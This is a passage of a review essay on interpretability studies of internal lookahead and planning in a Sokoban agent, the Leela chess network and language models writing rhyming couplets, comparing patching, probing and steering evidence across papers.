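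The same kernels can undo a bad route. When one end meets a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route and weakens it, which lets an alternative grow. The researchers tested this on a large level where the route from the target ran into a dead end. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the dead-end route survived and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 other levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions.

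The researchers found path channels, extension kernels and the same kind of competition between directions in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights. In the main network, this competition took its final form after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. They also used their account to improve the network. On zigzag levels, the network failed once the board reached 16 by 16, because the plan faded as it grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

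Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the network's route for no apparent reason.

### How the network chooses between routes

The kernels give the network lookahead, but planning also requires it to evaluate alternatives by their predicted results. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They looked for separate values for competing plans and found none, and the time the network needed for a level had little relation to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

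The 2025 study found a simpler way that the agent compares routes. When a level has two equally good routes, both appear in the path channels at first. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

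In this competition, the network tends to keep the route that connects first, whatever its total length. The researchers prepared a level with a route of 13 steps and another of 7, and started the network with both drawn to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two squares short, it chose the shorter. In normal play, the route that connects first is usually the shorter one, because all routes grow at a similar speed. But the competition doesn't compare returns, because the path channels contain nothing like the return's penalty for every extra step.

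The network therefore plans in a limited sense. It generates candidate routes, drops those that hit obstacles and keeps one that reaches a target, but it doesn't estimate how much reward each would bring. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and liken the path channels to a value function. The comparison is loose because a value function for this reward would account for route length.

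### What the reward contributed

These agents show that model-free training on long-run reward can produce planning, but it is unclear whether long-run reward was necessary, because none of the four papers reports training the same network with a discount factor near zero.

Such a run would be difficult to interpret. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent gets credit for pushing a box onto a target but none for walking up to the box, so it would probably solve few levels. If it then had no plans, the reason might be that it never learned to play. Later moves would also still influence what the network learns. Guez and colleagues' training method sends gradients back through 20 steps of memory, so errors at later moves train what the network stores at earlier ones, much as in a language model. Training with several intermediate discount factors would be more informative, because it would show whether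 plans get shorter as the discount factor falls. At 0.8, for example, a reward 50 steps away keeps about a thousandth of one percent of its value.

Another useful comparison would be with a similarly skilled agent trained without reward. Guez and colleagues trained their networks to copy an expert's moves, without reward, and the larger DRC again generalised better than the smaller one. They report only how well these networks predicted the expert's moves, so it is unknown whether the networks contain path channels. Evidence of lookahead in a chess network trained on single moves suggests that they might.

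Researchers have tested the *architecture* more thoroughly. Repeated ticks are not essential, since a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move reached 94% on medium levels after a billion steps, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of this shape too. Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker plan in a DRC with one layer and one tick, where the probe's F1 score was 72.3% and predictions of distant moves were less accurate. Memory isn't essential either, since a probe on all the layers together scored 84.5% in a ResNet, which has no memory. The ResNet builds its plan from scratch at every move, and the plan improves from the early to the middle layers.

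All of these networks are convolutional, however. A kernel that extends a route by one square is useful everywhere on the board only because the network applies the same weights to every square. The LSTM with a flat memory was trained with the same reward on the same levels, but it solved far fewer of them and did no better with extra time. So the reward alone was not enough to produce even this behavioural sign of planning. Whether transformers trained on Sokoban would learn a similar method is an open question.

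The variety of training levels affects how well the skill transfers to new ones. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the smaller DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the training levels, perhaps because there were too few easy ones to learn from first. A network trained on few levels could in principle memorise its responses, but the papers don't report looking for plans in the networks trained on the smaller sets.

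Irreversible moves make foresight more valuable, since an agent that could pull boxes would recover from many bad pushes by trial and error. This explanation fits the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, where it would otherwise have placed a box too soon. Testing the explanation would require training the same network on the same levels with pulling allowed, and none of the four papers reports that experiment.

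## Inside a chess network trained on single moves

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards that could arrive fifty moves later. Leela Chess Zero is an openly available chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy learns only from a target for the current move, yet several studies have found signs of lookahead in it. These studies examine a single pass through the engine's neural network, with search switched off.

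### What Leela's network learns to predict

Leela's training games come from self-play, in which the engine runs a tree search before every move for both sides. The network guides the search. Its policy head gives each legal move $a$ a prior probability $p_a$, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest

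$$q_a + \frac{c\,p_a\sqrt{n}}{n_a+1}$$

where $q_a$ is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, $n_a$ is its number of visits, $n$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ grows slowly as the search goes on.

Suppose the policy head gives a sacrifice a prior of only 5%. After 100 visits to other moves, the right-hand term is $0.5c$ for the untried sacrifice, but about $0.1c$ for a move with a prior of 60% and 60 visits, so the search will probably try the sacrifice soon. If the sacrifice leads to checkmate, its average value rises and the search gives it most of the later visits.

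As in AlphaZero, the policy head then learns to match the search's final visit counts, with the loss

$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\log p_a$$

If 930 of 1,000 visits went to the sacrifice, the target for that move is 0.93. Later moves affect this loss only through the search.

Future outcomes also influence the policy through the layers that the heads share. The value head learns to predict the final result of the game, and a third head learns to predict how many moves remain. Both future-oriented losses adjust the 15 layers that feed the policy head. If those layers learn to represent a coming checkmate because it helps predict the result, the policy head can use that information too.

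### Signs of lookahead in tactical puzzles

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed the network might also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

In the knight sacrifice mentioned earlier, the knight moves to g6 and the rook later mates on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move in studies of Leela, so the rook's move is the third.

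The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a small network with 390,000 parameters gave each of them at most 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the third move was predictable. This filter removes puzzles that can be solved with a modest number of patterns. But Leela has more than 200 times as many parameters, so it could store many patterns that the small network lacks.

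Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered board. In the example, patching h4 did the most damage in the middle layers, and by the late layers g6 mattered most.

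Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Patching alone cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching, because a pattern that included the whole mating arrangement would depend on h4, even though one that covered only the knight's surroundings would not.

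A transformer's attention heads move information between squares, and each head has weights that set how much moves from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often had a large weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the next test, the researchers set this weight to zero. The correct move's log odds then fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, though the effect was smaller in most. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect, so the drop is unlikely to come from disturbing the network in general. The result shows a route by which information about h4 can influence the move to g6, but it doesn't show what that information is.

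Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move would put a rook on a square, they blocked the rook heads from moving information from that square to any other, except the one the rook would come from. The network could still represent the rook's move but would have trouble representing its effects. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These results are harder to explain by a shallow pattern, because the network depends on what a piece would do from a square it has not reached.

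A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on the copy with random weights. But the random copy has learned no chess, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained network looks ahead or relies on a large collection of learned patterns.

The evidence is also uneven across positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the remaining 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in certain complex positions.

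### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest lines. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's lookahead.

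The effect depended on which moves landed on the same square. It was strong when two exchanges on different squares preceded a fifth move to a third square, but barely visible when the fifth move captured on the square where the fourth had landed. Cruz found a similar pattern for the third move. In some puzzles, the layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism for moves at different distances, which would be surprising if it had stored each line separately. Another head in the same layer was more active in positions without a forthcoming checkmate, so the network uses different parts for different kinds of position.

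To study alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for cases where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each step of both continuations a probability of at least 70%. Only 609 puzzles met these and other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line.

This shows that Leela can represent later moves from two lines, but it is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so weakening the case for one move raises the probability of its rival even if Leela doesn't compare the two. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

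A study of BT4, a newer Leela network, suggests that competing moves depend mostly on different features inside the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then found the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by an average of 7.05% in random positions and 1.63% in positions where Leela was confident.

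Leela may therefore score several moves in parallel and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. That would count as planning if each score reflected where the move leads. One of Lin and colleagues' cases suggests that it does. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook does not defend that square. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. So the score depended on whether Black could recapture, though this is a single position and the consequence is only one move away.

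### Solutions that the final layers override

In the same position, Leela didn't choose the checkmate. It gave the queen's capture a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gave too much weight to defense.

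In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek report finding the problem on a larger scale in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. To see which move the network would pick after a given layer, they switched off all later layers' contributions and read the policy from what remained. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

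They call these forgotten puzzles. Using criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of each solution after the first moves were played for it. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. About 46% end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

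The obvious explanation would be that lookahead fails in these positions, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests:

- Patching again showed an unusually large effect at the third move's landing square.
- Removing the single weight in layer 12 again did serious damage in some positions, with a drop in log odds of over 1.5 in more than a tenth of them.
- A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

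The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move already had a low probability. But the lookahead still affected the output. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the single weight reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The network can compute a good line and still not play it, because other computations also affect each move's score. Suppose that after the middle layers a sacrifice scores 3 and a quiet move scores 2, giving them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If a late layer lowers the sacrifice's score by 2 because it exposes the king, the probabilities swap. The lookahead still raises the sacrifice's probability, but not enough to make it the top move.

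Much of the override seems to happen at the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first before the last layer's final block of computation. Yet the last layer makes Leela much stronger overall. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670.

The researchers tested whether a preference for safe play causes the override. They used measures from an older version of Stockfish to see how each layer's policy weighted traits such as king safety and threats. The middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers gave more weight to safety.

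The researchers then shifted the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight on countering the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction of the shift from ordinary games and chose its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On those 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

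This is good evidence that safety preferences contribute to the override, but the figure probably overstates how much. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so some of the gain may come from making Leela more aggressive in general. The researchers have not identified the exact computation that produces the safety preference.

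The policy's loss seems to favor the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution. They think these positions probably never occurred in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) raises the related concern that Leela learns from games played with search, while a network playing without search reaches different positions.

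Forgotten puzzles limit what either behaviour or internal evidence can show alone, because a network may have a working lookahead mechanism and still choose the wrong move. The outputs of Leela's heads can also conflict. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move Leela chose.

### Whether the lookahead came from search or from game results

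Leela's policy learned to look ahead even though its own loss has no explicit term for the future. But a planner produced the policy's targets, and the value head learned from game results through layers it shares with the policy. Leela therefore doesn't show that lookahead can arise without future information elsewhere in training.

Researchers could separate these sources by training two networks with Leela's architecture. One would learn only to match the search's visit counts, without a value head or a head that predicts the remaining moves. The other would learn only from game results, for example by making moves from won games more likely, with no search at any stage. Running the same lookahead tests on both would show whether either source is enough to produce lookahead. The networks would need similar playing strength, since a weak one might lack lookahead only because it had not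 learned enough chess. The Sokoban agents show that training on outcomes can be enough in another game, but with a different architecture.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's moves comes close to one side of this comparison, because its targets came from search and its loss included no game results. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' work may also have produced internal lookahead, but did not test for it.

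Maia-3, a related chess transformer, learned to imitate human moves instead of an engine's search. It takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can vary the skill it imitates without changing its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested the effect of removing each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network, by an average of 0.88 layers for one kind of knight fork. But the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, so it does not appear to measure how far ahead the network looks.

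Testing Maia-3 directly for lookahead would show whether a network needs training targets from a tree search to develop it. The training data would still reflect planning, because human players also look ahead. Maia-3 also predicts the result of the game, so researchers would still need to separate any effect of learning to predict results from the effect of learning moves.

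## Inside language models trained on the next token

Leela's policy learned to match the results of a search. A language model gets most of its training without search, by predicting the next token of texts written mostly by people. Rhyming couplets are a good way to test such a model for lookahead, because the end of the first line restricts the last word of the second, which comes much later.

In the earlier couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the activations at the line break should differ depending on whether the model has already chosen "rabbit" or will improvise the rhyme. If it has already chosen, those activations may carry the rhyme, and changing them should change both the last word of the couplet and some of the words leading up to it. A model that improvises doesn't need to store a rhyme at the line break.

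Tests at the last word of the first line are harder to interpret. The activations at "grab it" encode the sound of those words whether or not the model plans, and a transformer can attend to earlier words at any point. If a researcher changes those activations to resemble those of a word that rhymes with "green", even a model that improvises will pick up the new sound when it reaches the end of the second line. Evidence of lookahead has to come from the words between "grab it" and the end of the second line.

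### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the coming rhyme inside their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated part of the network with 30 million features of the kind Lin and colleagues used for Leela, and labelled each feature by the texts that activate it. They then traced which features influenced each word.

Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word, and they also contributed to "like" by activating features for comparisons.

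The researchers then edited the activations of Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude became more likely to end the next line with "habit" and changed the rest of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edits steered the final word only when made at the line break. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

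The 70% measures how well Claude writes towards a word chosen for it, not how often it chooses one itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included any for the word it planned. The tracing method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens.

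This is good evidence of lookahead in the couplets where it appears, but no experiment showed that Claude chose between "rabbit" and "habit" by comparing where they would lead.

### Preparing for a single word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write a context that suits it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" even without that representation, so representing "Austin" alone would not count as planning.

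One study examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a case that requires very little foresight. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word after it, "accountant". All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct.

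In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features for "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely in examples the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples it had got wrong, while boosting random features did not help. The features had little effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models default to "a".

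A feature for "accountant" might favour "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing the model's other features. The feature's effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of that effect passes through other features.

In another test, the model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". The small models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number after either verb, but they didn't use the answer to prepare the verb and produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose the right verb. The results did not extend to Spanish, where the models often chose the wrong article and interventions had little effect.

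Couplets require the model to prepare over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the largest of the five models completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its features suggest that it mostly improvises. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and many of the words before it changed too. To test whether these changes helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered versions of the second line, then had the model complete each with the replacement features still in place. The model was about equally likely to produce the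 new rhyme in both, so the altered wording had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely.

The largest model did sometimes prepare a short phrase. In a few of its couplets, a feature for a particular final word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers boosted such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "in the night". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, made sense and were adapted to fit the word.

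### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the evidence from Claude consists of a few examples in a closed model that outsiders can't examine. They used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the model's activations over 85 first lines. To steer a model from one sound to another, they added

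$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

to its activations at a single token, where $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ are the averages for the two sounds.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Maar and colleagues count this as evidence of forward planning, but steering would also work on a model that improvises, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches it, because the edit changes the sound the model uses to make that choice.

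Their regeneration test is more informative. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers then deleted the first line and the word "trick", and asked the model to finish what remained. The model could no longer see "brick", so if it still tended to choose a word with the same sound, the remaining words of the second line must have made that sound more likely. All 23 models chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance.

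Some of this could come from the topic, since a line about a bird's wing may lead to one about singing even if the rhyme has no influence. Steering largely removes this problem because it changes the intended rhyme but not the first line. The same model continued the line about the brick house with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick" when steered towards the sound of "rain". Across the models, steered lines led back to their new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one.

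A model can get a full score on the test even if it starts preparing for the rhyme just before reaching it. For example, the words "sun and" make "rain" likely, but the model may have selected them only a moment earlier. Hanna and Ameisen saw this kind of short-range preparation in the phrase "in the night".

The models also seem to prepare for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

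Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B is almost the same size as Gemma 2 9B, but it could be steered only at the last word. The researchers found a feature in each model that responds to words rhyming with "night". In Gemma 2 9B, this feature is also active at the line break after such a word, but not at the end of the second line, when the rhyme is complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is no more active at the line break after such a word than after other words.

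In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information from the end of a couplet's first line into the second. In four couplets, giving just these heads the activations they would have had under steering reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations partway through the second line.

### Information that a model stores but does not use

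In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can read at the line break with what the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used the probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

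A test on couplets compared a probe's accuracy at the line break with its accuracy at the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the probe was more accurate at the line break at every model size, and the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap, but the largest model in each family did.

To see whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model switched rhymes. The table shows how often it did, in percent, when they replaced the activations at every layer for that position.

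| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

None of the ten other models exceeded 7% at the line break. Most models therefore store information about the rhyme there but rely on the last word of the first line when they write. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word matters in the early layers, and the line break matters instead from around layer 30. Five attention heads move most of the information from the last word to the line break.

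The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the percentages are imprecise. The estimate for the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B was 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. But this imprecision is too small to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models, and steering experiments on the largest model in each family showed the same pattern.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in stories between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. They asked models to write a sentence introducing a new animal, and a probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced all of those activations with ones from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model produced that other animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences were also too general to require choosing the animal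 in advance, since "small, curious" fits many animals besides a fox.

### Which models plan depends on the criterion

The three studies overlap in the models they tested but reach different conclusions about couplets.

| Study | What the test requires | Models that pass on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | The rhyme representation changes the last word and makes the earlier words suit it | None of the five clearly |
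| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the second line favours that rhyme without the first | All 23, more weakly in small models |
| Ma and Rui | Changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only, of 14 |

Ma and Rui agree with Maar and colleagues about where steering works in the models that both tested, but disagree about what that means. A model that keeps drawing on the last word of the first line may still choose its next words to prepare for the rhyme, so it could pass the regeneration test and fail the test at the line break. A model could also store the rhyme at the line break and use it only to choose the final word. Ma and Rui located the information that determines the rhyme, but did not measure whether the earlier words prepare for it.

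The disagreement over Qwen3 is more direct, because Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the wording favours the rhyme, and so did Maar and colleagues, but their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. The regeneration test removes the first line, so the wording is the only clue left. Qwen3 models probably prepare for rhymes a little, mostly over short distances.

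### How next-token prediction can reward lookahead

A line of verse shows how the plans of human writers, which *Non-myopia stories* points to, can make lookahead useful for next-token prediction. Suppose a model has to predict the next word $w$ in the line, given the text so far, $c$. If $r$ is the word that will end the line, then

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\, p(w \mid c, r)$$

Poets who plan to end the line with "rabbit" might follow "His hunger was" with "like" 40% of the time, while poets who plan to end it with "habit" might do so 4% of the time. If both endings are equally likely, the best prediction for "like" is 22%. A model that works out the likely endings can make such predictions for first lines it has never seen. If poets chose the rhyme only when they reached it, the rhyme would not affect whether they wrote "like", and considering it early would not help the model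 predict that word.

The incentive comes from the loss on "like" itself. The gradient from later tokens can add to it by training the model to store information at the line break for use at the end of the line. But neither requires the model to represent the possible endings, since it could learn direct associations between rhyme sounds and common phrases.

Larger models have more room for such computations. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that preparing for a word is computationally demanding, partly because choosing "an" and writing towards a rhyme need different mechanisms. A model may learn each mechanism only after it has exhausted simpler ways to lower its loss, and it may learn those for common cases first. This would explain why the Qwen-3 models learned to prepare articles before rhymes. It also fits the finding by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues that how far ahead a network's activations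 carried information depended more on the task than on the loss.

Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B does not, even though it has nearly eight times as many parameters, so size alone does not explain which models use it. Ma and Rui do not determine whether Gemma's architecture or its training is responsible.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models all had further training after next-token prediction. Developers commonly use this stage to reward whole answers or to favour one answer over another. A reward for a good couplet depends on how the couplet ends, so it trains the model's choice of every earlier word on a future outcome. Lookahead in these models therefore can't be credited to next-token prediction alone.

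Base models, which developers release without this stage, provide a cleaner test. Maar and colleagues examined the base version of every model except Qwen3 32B. Steering changed the rhyme in the base models too, though less reliably in the weakest ones. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so those two models did not need instruction tuning to learn to use the line break.

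It is less clear whether later training strengthens lookahead. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the measures that Maar and colleagues used, but they also rhymed better, and models that rhyme better tend to score higher. Hanna and Ameisen got mixed results. Base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is". They attribute this to the training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Instruction tuning also usually trains models to imitate written answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reward.

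Hanna and Ameisen suspect that rewarding a model for its own text would put more pressure on it to plan. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets "an" as its next input. During reward training, it has to continue from its own "a" and either make a grammatical error or change the noun. They did not test this. A direct test would compare copies of one model saved just before and just after the reward stage, using couplets that both copies can rhyme.
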